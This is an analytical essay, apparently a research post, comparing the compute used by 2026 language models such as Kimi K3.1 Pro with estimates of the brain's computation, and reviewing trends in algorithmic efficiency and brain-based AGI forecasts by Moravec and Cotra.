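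The companies behind the strongest models don't publish the models' sizes, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI does. In November 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download. About 104 billion of those parameters are active for each token, according to a Chinese news report on the release (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). At 100 tokens a second, the model performs about 2.1×10^13 FLOP/s, or 1/48 of Carlsmith's figure.

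K3.1 Pro performs close to the best models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model did less well on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions, where it came first among downloadable models but thirteenth overall.

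For the closed models, we have only outsiders' guesses. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 450 billion active parameters, down from an earlier guess of 650 billion. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed perhaps 800 billion for the larger Claude Mythos.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second | Compared with a 10^13 brain | Compared with a 10^15 brain | Compared with a 10^20 brain |
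|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 billion | 8×10^12 | 0.8 times | 1/125 | 1/12,500,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 2.1×10^13 | 2 times | 1/48 | 1/4,800,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 models (guess) | 450 billion | 9×10^13 | 9 times | 1/11 | 1/1,100,000 |
| Claude Mythos (guess) | 800 billion | 1.6×10^14 | 16 times | 1/6 | 1/625,000 |

A hundred tokens a second is also faster than human thought, if the two can be compared at all. A commenter on *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* cites a figure of about 13 tokens a second for human speed, from the compute forecast published with the scenario *AI 2027*. At that speed K3.1 Pro would need only 2.7×10^12 FLOP/s, about a quarter of the lowest estimate for the brain. But nobody has measured how many tokens a human thought corresponds to, and a figure ten times higher is hard to rule out.

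### What the sum leaves out

The rule counts only the computation that uses the network's parameters. A language model also compares each new token with the earlier text, a step called attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. In a typical large network, with 60 layers that each handle 7,000 numbers per token, full attention takes about 1.7 million FLOP for every earlier token. With 10,000 earlier tokens, that adds about a fifth to the compute the 40-billion-parameter model needs for each new token. With a million, attention takes 1.7×10^12 FLOP for each new token, and the total is more than 20 times what the rule gives. At 100 tokens a second, that would be about 1.8×10^14 FLOP/s, nearly a fifth of Carlsmith's figure. Engineers work hard to avoid this computation. K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens, and Moonshot replaced some of its full attention with a version that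 covers only part of the text.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison with a person, because many write out pages of working that the user may never see before they answer. The rule still gives the right number of operations per second, but the answer takes longer to arrive. We should therefore count all the FLOP that a task takes and divide by the time a person would need. Suppose the 40-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of working, which takes 8×10^15 FLOP. Matching the speed of a person who needs an hour for the same problem takes about 2×10^12 FLOP/s, or about 1.3×10^14 FLOP/s if the person needs only a minute.

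The extra reasoning clearly helps. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 after the first stage of training, but o3, which reasons at length, scored 149 on Anthropic's index of ability, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. An estimate based only on a network's size would miss part of the compute o3 uses to get that result.

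Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each AI agent it set to do alignment research. The commenter who cited the figure for human speed calculated that this would buy at most about a million tokens an hour from Claude Opus 4.6, or roughly 280 a second. If the guess of 450 billion active parameters is right, such an agent performed up to 2.5×10^14 FLOP/s, a quarter of Carlsmith's figure. This estimate leaves out the text the agent read, which is cheaper to buy but also takes computing.

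Companies often run many agents on one problem. Forty-eight copies of K3.1 Pro would together use about as much computing as Carlsmith estimates for one brain, so a discovery by a team that large isn't evidence that less than brain-scale computing is enough. The fair comparison is with a team of people, who use one brain each. Agents are also hard to count. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that one model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Applying the rule to each conversation, not to the chips, avoids this problem.

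The chips need a higher rating than the rule suggests because, according to the Together AI figures, systems that answer users often achieve less than 10% of their hardware's rated speed. At that level, K3.1 Pro would need chips rated at more than 2×10^14 FLOP/s.

The rule's biggest omission is memory. K3.1 Pro's parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Byrnes's gaming card has four times the FLOP/s that the rule requires, but it would take 59 of these cards to hold even the compressed model. To produce 100 tokens a second for one user, the system would also have to read about 5×10^12 bytes a second, five times what one card can manage. Data centres make this affordable by using each read for many users at once. K3.1 Pro is far too big for a gaming PC, but if one parameter corresponds to one synapse, it is about a thirty-sixth the size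 of a brain, which puts it well below brain scale in memory as well as in FLOP/s.

One might also object that a language model does only part of a brain's job. When Byrnes compared GPT-3 with the cortex, he assumed that GPT-3 does the kind of thinking done by about a tenth of the cortex. If the same share applied to a whole brain of 10^15 FLOP/s, K3.1 Pro should be compared with 10^14 FLOP/s, and it would use about a fifth of that amount rather than a forty-eighth of the whole-brain figure. A tenth is only his guess, and models now do many more kinds of work than GPT-3 did, but the correction is large enough to matter.

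### Thirty years of a brain

The comparison reverses for training compute. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 30.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN quotes the announcement as adding that many of them "used considerably less", and reports a clarification that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter in the same discussion thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and considers a figure of 3×10^26 for one of them. By Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing, 10^26 FLOP is 100 times as much as a brain uses in 30 years.

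The result depends heavily on which brain we choose:

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP in 30 years | 10^26 FLOP of training is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 | 300,000 years |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 3,000 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 | 30 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^29 | 11 days |

If Carlsmith's central figure is right, today's models need less computation than a brain to run but much more to learn. Some people explain the difference in learning by saying that a brain has so many synapses that it could keep benefiting from experience for millions of years, but early humans would have died of other causes long before then. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's capacity is smaller than the argument requires, and he points out that people's skills often stop improving long before they die. A child also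 inherits a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a network starts from random numbers, so 10^24 FLOP isn't all the computation needed to produce an educated adult.

If the brain performs 10^20 operations per second, as the highest estimates suggest, Claude would have learned to program, write and prove theorems with no more computing than a brain uses in 11 days. Either these models learn vastly more efficiently than people, or most of the brain's operations contribute little to learning such things. The second explanation seems much more likely, since the models read more text than anyone could in a lifetime. That makes 10^20 a poor candidate for a minimum requirement for training.

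The training figures have affected policy recommendations. Anthropic used 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation when it supported a California AI law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, because the higher threshold can miss capable models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, though he still considers computing essential to AI research.

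### What the systems can do

Some of the strongest results are in mathematics. According to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), AGI Society's review of the evidence on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In September 2026 OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the famous problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI says a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check.

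Astra's other scores are lower. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can use a computer. Even with software tools, it scored only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines.

Models can also keep working on one problem for a long time. In an internal test that Moonshot AI describes, Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking around an existing anatomical model with 402 muscle components. It analysed its experiments, diagnosed problems and refined the program that controlled the walking. The simulated person collapsed within seconds at first, but by the end it could walk for 11.2 seconds. When changing the rewards did not improve the arm movements, K3.1 Pro instead ran separate experiments on how the simulated body moved. K3.1 Pro's size is public, unlike Astra's, so the estimate of computing is for the same model that did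 the work.

In mathematics and in the walking test, a program can quickly check whether a model is succeeding. Nobody has a comparable program for judging which research question is worth asking or which finding matters most. If models improve fastest where such checks exist, their weakness elsewhere may come from the lack of a good way to train judgement, which more FLOP/s in the finished system would not necessarily fix.

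### Whether they count as general

After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it. The AGI Society therefore compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed, and noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

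In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to explore unfamiliar environments, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Both tests used the same network, so the difference came from what the surrounding software let it remember. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that a perfect score would not prove that a system is general.

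Other proposed tests remain open. They include a "coffee test", usually described as going into a strange kitchen and making a cup of coffee, and an employment test, suggested by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, of whether a machine can do the jobs that people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. It also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems, since a different OpenAI model generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. The same warning applies to compute. A single general AI that used less compute than a proposed minimum would refute that minimum, but a proof by one model, a programming score from another and a parameter count from a third do not show that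 such a system exists.

The systems of late 2026 are not general by the definition used here. An AI that could do nearly all of people's cognitive work should score higher than 72.6% at using a computer, and it should keep learning as it works, which today's models do poorly. They are close enough, though, to count as general under a looser definition. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks that the first large language models were already general, although they were barely articulate. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while a poor language model can be general because there is no fixed list of things one can ask it to do.

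If GPT-3 counts as general AI, then general AI does not require 10^15 FLOP/s. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for each token, so at 100 tokens a second it performs 3.5×10^13 FLOP/s, about 1/29 of Carlsmith's figure. But people who say that general AI needs a brain's worth of computing usually mean an AI that could replace a competent worker, which GPT-3 clearly could not do.

### What a defender can still say

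Someone who thinks general AI needs at least brain-scale computing can accept every number above and still argue that the claim is untested, because none of these systems does everything a brain does, and the missing abilities may be the ones that need a lot of compute.

Learning on the job is the most important of them. A person can learn from a mistake and remember the lesson for years. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it loses what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it. The simplest remedy would be to train the model on every token as it works. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to correct it. K3.1 Pro would therefore need three times as much computing, or about 6×10^13 FLOP/s, which is still a sixteenth of Carlsmith's figure. But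 nobody knows how to make this work well. Networks that train on new material tend to lose some of what they knew, and a method that prevents this could need a much larger network, as Byrnes's second correction suggests.

The need for enormous amounts of data mainly affects the compute used in training, but it could also affect the compute used to run a system, because larger networks learn more from each example. If the only practical way to match a person's ability to learn from a few examples is to build a network 50 times larger than K3.1 Pro, with 50 times as many active parameters, running it will take about as much compute as Carlsmith estimates for the brain. Roughly brain-scale computing would then be a practical minimum until somebody found a better learning method, and nobody has shown that such a method is impossible.

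Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, draws the opposite conclusion from current models' need for so much data. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing for the simplest query. He expects it to be "much more compact than us" and to learn and reason better. The data needs of current models can therefore support either side, depending on whether one attributes them to the difficulty of learning or to the poor quality of today's methods.

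A weaker reply is that AI systems lack bodies. Much of the brain controls muscles and interprets what the eyes see, but a general AI in the sense used here needs to do only the cognitive work. People who are paralysed or blind do that work too. If anything, this is a reason to expect general AI to need less computing than a whole brain.

Uneven ability is a stronger objection. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. Someone who thinks brain-scale computing is necessary could argue that creativity and judgement require the brain's extra operations. That's possible, but they would then have to explain why so much else turned out to need much less compute. In 2020 someone might have made the same argument about writing working software or proving theorems, and AI systems now do both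 with a small fraction of 10^15 FLOP/s per agent, if the guesses about model sizes are even roughly right.

The plausibility of a brain-scale minimum depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the minimum is 10^20 FLOP/s, the abilities K3.1 Pro lacks must need millions of times as much computing as all the abilities it has. That is logically possible, but it needs some support, which the studies of dendrites don't provide. If the minimum is 10^15, the missing abilities must need about 50 times as much computing as the existing ones, or perhaps only six times as much if we start from the guess for Mythos. A single important discovery about what today's models lack could account for a gap of that size. A minimum of 10^13 raises no such difficulty, because K3.1 Pro already uses twice that much at 100 tokens a second.

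The practical floor is harder to defend than the strict one, because it concerns what engineers can build with foreseeable methods, and they are getting closer to general AI with systems that run well below 10^15. A forecaster who used 10^15 as an anchor and allowed a factor of 100 on either side still has no reason to abandon that estimate, since all four models in the table lie within that range or just outside it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders centred their estimate on 10^20 to 10^21. Their range extends five orders of magnitude lower, to 10^15, but every model in the table runs on less. They could correctly answer that none of these models is yet transformative by their definition.

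## How fast the compute needed for a given ability has fallen

A practical minimum for compute lasts only until someone finds a better method, so it matters how quickly methods improve. Researchers measure this by choosing a level of performance and tracking, year by year, the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Most of these studies measure the compute used to train a system, but the claim about the brain is about the compute needed to run one, which may fall at a different rate.

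### Matching an old score with less training

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. Hernandez and Brown estimated the compute needed to reach that score by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed during training. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

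The result depends on some details of the training. AlexNet had done almost all of its learning after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If training had stopped there, the reduction in compute would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the newer networks often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Most of the reduction in training compute came from faster learning. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the images but only half as many operations per image. Running a finished network on an image takes a roughly constant share of the operations needed to train it on that image, so running compute only halved while training compute fell 44-fold. Another network in the comparison, ShuffleNet, cut the operations per image by a factor of 5.5. Hernandez and Brown weren't looking for the network that takes the least compute to run, so a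 larger reduction may be possible.

For language models, it is hard to find one test that stays useful for long, because new models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then had to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Meta had trained several sizes of its LLaMA models with the same methods, which showed how much extra compute alone raises ability:

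ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from compute, about 0.168 on their scale, and b is the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because the three LLaMA families give different values of k.

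Other recent estimates are mostly higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. It estimates that the compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Fits of this kind rely on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that difference would be a reduction of more than 200 million-fold.

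In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He finds such rates slightly suspicious, because DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, and tenfold a year would imply a million-fold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data.

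Patel and Han (2026) tested that idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with the published methods and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. In training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, newer methods and data together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Measured separately, better data cut it by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better model design by a factor of 3.7.

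### Five years at different rates

Suppose reaching some ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today, the figure Kaplan gives as an upper limit for most 2026 Claude models. The table shows how much training compute the same ability would take five years from now.

| Annual reduction | Source of the rate | Reduction over five years | Training FLOP still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 9.5-fold | 10^25 |
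| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 32-fold | 3×10^24 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 7,800-fold | 1.3×10^22 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 100,000-fold | 10^21 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end | 310 million-fold | 3×10^17 |

A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. The compute requirement would drop below that in less than three years if it fell sixfold a year, or in more than six years if it fell twofold a year.

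The last row is hard to believe, because an RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, performs 3×10^17 FLOP in about an hour. These rates describe a few recent years, and no theory predicts how long they can continue. At sixfold a year, 10^26 FLOP would shrink to a single operation in about 33 years, so the fall has to slow before then.

### Smaller models that match older ones

Prices give a rough idea of how the compute needed to run a model has changed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell about five- to tenfold a year. Part of that drop came from cheaper chips and competition between companies, so the number of operations needed must have fallen more slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that running efficiency improves about threefold a year. If the first general AI needed 10^15 FLOP/s and this rate held,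 an equally able system five years later would need about 4×10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the lowest estimate for the brain.

Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. It also takes far less compute to run, because it uses about 3.6 billion parameters for each token, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. At 100 tokens a second, that is about 7×10^11 FLOP/s instead of 3.5×10^13. The reduction per question is smaller, because gpt-oss-20b writes out some reasoning before it answers.

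Running compute has fallen partly because of better methods and partly because developers can train a small network for much longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. According to Patel and Han, leading models now train on up to 100 times as much data as would be efficient by that standard, partly to make them cheaper to run. Some of the fall in running compute therefore comes from using more compute in training. Reasoning models shift compute the other way, from training to running. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that training compute used to be a good measure of how much compute an ability needs, but no longer is when a model can improve its answers by computing for longer.

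### Learning from a larger model

According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, distillation accounts for most of the fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ordinary text shows the small model only which word came next. The large model can also supply the probability it gave to every other word, so the small model learns more from each example. The large model can also write new training text for whatever the small model is meant to learn.

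DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But it could not have been distilled without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the published training figure may omit the compute used to train the larger model.

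Epoch AI explains that a developer who has never trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to get beyond what 10^25 FLOP can already achieve. If the only way to make a small general AI is to build a large one first, the practical minimum for training has to include the compute used to train the large one. Running the small model, however, requires only enough operations per second for that model. A regulator who monitors only large training runs might detect the first general AI but miss the smaller models distilled from it.

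### From the data centre to a gaming card

Epoch AI has also compared the best models of each period with the best that could run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs less than $2,500. The models that fit on one card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and performs about 10^14 FLOP/s at ordinary precision, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

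Epoch AI thinks that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the true delay may be longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put downloadable models, with no limit on size, six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity. But the best of those are much too big for a single gaming card, and K3.1 Pro would need dozens.

Small models can also store less knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of two bits per parameter, at which a model with 4 billion parameters can hold about a gigabyte of facts. Patel and Han say that developers therefore have to choose a small model's training data carefully, whereas a large model has enough spare capacity to take in almost anything. As a result, a small model can match a larger one on the subjects in a test while knowing much less about everything else. General AI has to cover nearly all cognitive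 work, so matching scores on a few tests are weaker evidence about its requirements than they seem. Searching a library would make up for a small model's missing facts, though perhaps not for missing skills.

### Seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model is an extreme case of a small network doing well at a difficult task. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced it for puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. With 7 million parameters, the model solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. It did better than most language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

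It does this by reusing the same small network. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the model starts with the puzzle, a first attempt at the answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times.

All this repetition takes computing. A large ARC grid has 900 squares, and if the network applies its 7 million parameters to every square, one pass takes about 1.3×10^10 FLOP. With 20 passes in each of the 16 rounds, a puzzle would take about 4×10^12 FLOP. The language model in the earlier example, with 40 billion active parameters, uses that much to produce 50 tokens. It might well write thousands of tokens on a puzzle, so the small network still saves computing, but far less than a comparison of parameters suggests.

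The model is also a specialist, with no initial general training on text or pictures. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that it learns from scratch on the competition's own tasks and stores some learned numbers for each task in addition to the 7 million parameters. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) adds that the training relied heavily on altered copies of the puzzles. At two bits per parameter, the network could hold less than 2 megabytes of facts, hardly more than an adult knows about English alone.

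This small specialist network, like the phone chess program Pocket Fritz, shows that people can greatly overestimate the computing a task needs. It would be evidence against a minimum compute requirement for general AI only if a general AI could consist of a modest number of such specialists, or if reusing a small network also worked for all other tasks, and nobody has shown either.

### Gains that depend on scale

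*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain that gain but could account for less than a factor of 100, even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more training it then needed. Most individual improvements made less than a twofold difference. All of them together cut the training needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017.

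They then compared LSTMs with transformers, which are built around attention, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated the trend to the scale of 2023 training runs, the gap reached 352-fold. Around 2022, developers also corrected a mistaken rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data, which cut the compute needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of about 3,400-fold. The 2024 study had attributed only about a fifth of the progress to the transformer.

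The large numbers come from extending the LSTM trend by roughly five orders of magnitude of training compute beyond the experiments, in which the biggest LSTM had about 20 million parameters. Nobody trained an LSTM with 2023 levels of compute, so most of the 352-fold reduction in compute is relative to a hypothetical system. At 10^16 FLOP, an amount of compute people did use to train LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate perhaps 20-fold progress over the whole period. The slow progress Patel and Han found for small models fits this pattern.

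These results give some support to the idea of a practical floor. If the biggest improvements help only very large systems, past progress is little evidence of how well anyone could do with small ones. Such improvements would also be harder to discover without a lot of computing, since they look unimpressive in small experiments. But none of this shows that there is a floor at brain scale or any other particular level.

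Scale may not have much effect on recent estimates either. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects AI companies to compare each new model with methods only a year or so old, and training budgets grow much less in that time than they did between 2012 and 2023. In his invented example, a company trains a model on 3×10^25 FLOP, and the previous year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the new methods on last year's budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5×10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is still 2.5-fold. Davidson wants companies to publish such comparisons because outsiders can't make them.

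### How a floor would appear in the data

If the compute needed for an ability falls, the earlier figures were not minimums. Each new figure is also only an upper bound, so the trend doesn't show how low the requirement can go. General AI doesn't have a first figure yet, because no system has achieved it.

None of these studies has observed a floor. Ho and colleagues' range includes zero improvement because their estimate is uncertain, not because progress stopped for a time. To find a floor, researchers would have to follow one fixed ability for years and see the least compute needed for it level off while people were still trying hard to reduce it. Often people stop trying. Hardly anyone now works on reaching AlexNet's score with less compute, so a plateau there would show only that researchers had lost interest.

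The choice of baseline can also make progress appear to be zero. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixtures of experts. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress.

OpenAI, and Kaplan for Anthropic, have recently published curves showing how well each company's successive models predict text before any later training. The predictions are still improving, but they would have to level off eventually even with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A plateau would therefore not necessarily reveal a minimum amount of compute. To look for a minimum, the companies would need to publish the least compute that reached each level of prediction, year by year.

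Even a real plateau may be temporary. The smallest published network that could imitate a rat neuron stayed the same size for about three years, until Spieler and colleagues shrank it more than a thousandfold. A plateau would be stronger evidence of a minimum if many groups had tried very different methods and all got stuck at about the same level. For sorting, we can be sure there is a minimum, because there is a proof that no method based on comparing names can do much better than merge sort, which dates from 1945.

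## Forecasts built on brain-scale figures, and how they fared

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when general AI would arrive and how much it would cost. Some of the predicted dates have passed, and others now look doubtful. What went wrong, and whether the brain figure caused the error, depends partly on whether each forecaster used the figure as a target date, an anchor or a minimum.

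### Moravec's date

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that "strong AI", an older name for general AI, would arrive in about 2010. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he put the brain at 10^13 operations per second, extended a graph of computing power, and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed by then. (The figure of 10^14 comes from his later work.) He treated the brain figure as a target, so he expected AI when hardware reached it.

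Hardware that matched Moravec's figure for the brain arrived on time. Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008, though Japan's Earth Simulator, one of the fastest machines, passed 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002. General AI did not follow, which counts against the idea that brain-scale hardware is enough in practice, at least if Moravec's figure was right. This doesn't settle whether brain-scale hardware is a minimum requirement. Nobody built a general AI that ran on less, which would have disproved a minimum, but nobody knew how to write the program for a computer of any speed, so the lack of one isn't evidence for a minimum either.

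The brain figure may have been too low, but only a large error would explain the missed forecast. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Moravec says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would delay the date by only about seven years. At that rate, the figure would have to be too low by more than four orders of magnitude to explain why there was still no general AI in 2026, which would put the brain above 10^17. Some published estimates are that high, but missing software is a simpler explanation. Moravec also left out the computing needed for training.

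Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted Moravec's later figure to about 3×10^13 FLOP/s and found that this much computing already cost about $3 an hour. She reasoned that if Moravec was right about the brain, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution." She concluded that if people were sure hardware had passed the human level uneventfully, they could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

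The price of brain-scale computing was uncertain because estimates of how much computing it required varied widely. At 2015 prices, Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second would have cost $1,000 an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for simulating a brain in increasing detail would have cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. Grace estimated that prices fell tenfold every four years. At that rate, even the most detailed simulation would compete with a worker paid $100 an hour by 2055.

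By 1997 Moravec had moved his date for humanlike machines to the 2020s, because he thought they would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace found this puzzling. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for three years costs about 16 cents an hour, and she thought someone would build an AI once the hardware cost $1 million. Using $1 million instead of $1,000 makes the forecast more than a decade earlier, even with the same figure for the brain. In 2009 Moravec said it would take another 20 or 30 years.

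### Cotra's six hypotheses

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report written at Open Philanthropy, is the most influential forecast of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then forecast when somebody could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods.

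She started from a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Because she judged AI software to be less sophisticated than the brain, she raised this tenfold and assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10^16. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she inferred that it would have about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses. Training compute then follows from a formula:

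training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the model's running compute in FLOP/s. H is the "effective horizon length", which Epoch AI explains as the amount of data, measured here in seconds, needed to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. This takes almost no time when a model is learning to predict the next word, but may take months when it is learning to plan a long project. N is the number of horizons the model must be trained on, which grows with the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8.

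A model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second and needs 10^15 horizons would take 10^31 FLOP to train if each horizon lasts one second, and 10^38 if each lasts 10^7 seconds, or about four months. Those are roughly the lowest and highest medians that Cotra gives for neural networks, and she calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

She considered six hypotheses, and later summaries differ about their number and size. These are the weights in her own report:

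| Hypothesis | Where the training compute comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to adulthood, raised about 1,000-fold | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network running on 10^16 FLOP/s, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | The same running compute, but about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium and long horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days, or after months or years | 45% together |
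| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

The evolution hypothesis hardly depends on the human brain. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor computed at about 10^4 FLOP/s, like a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10^21 such animals alive at a time over about 10^16 seconds of evolution, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

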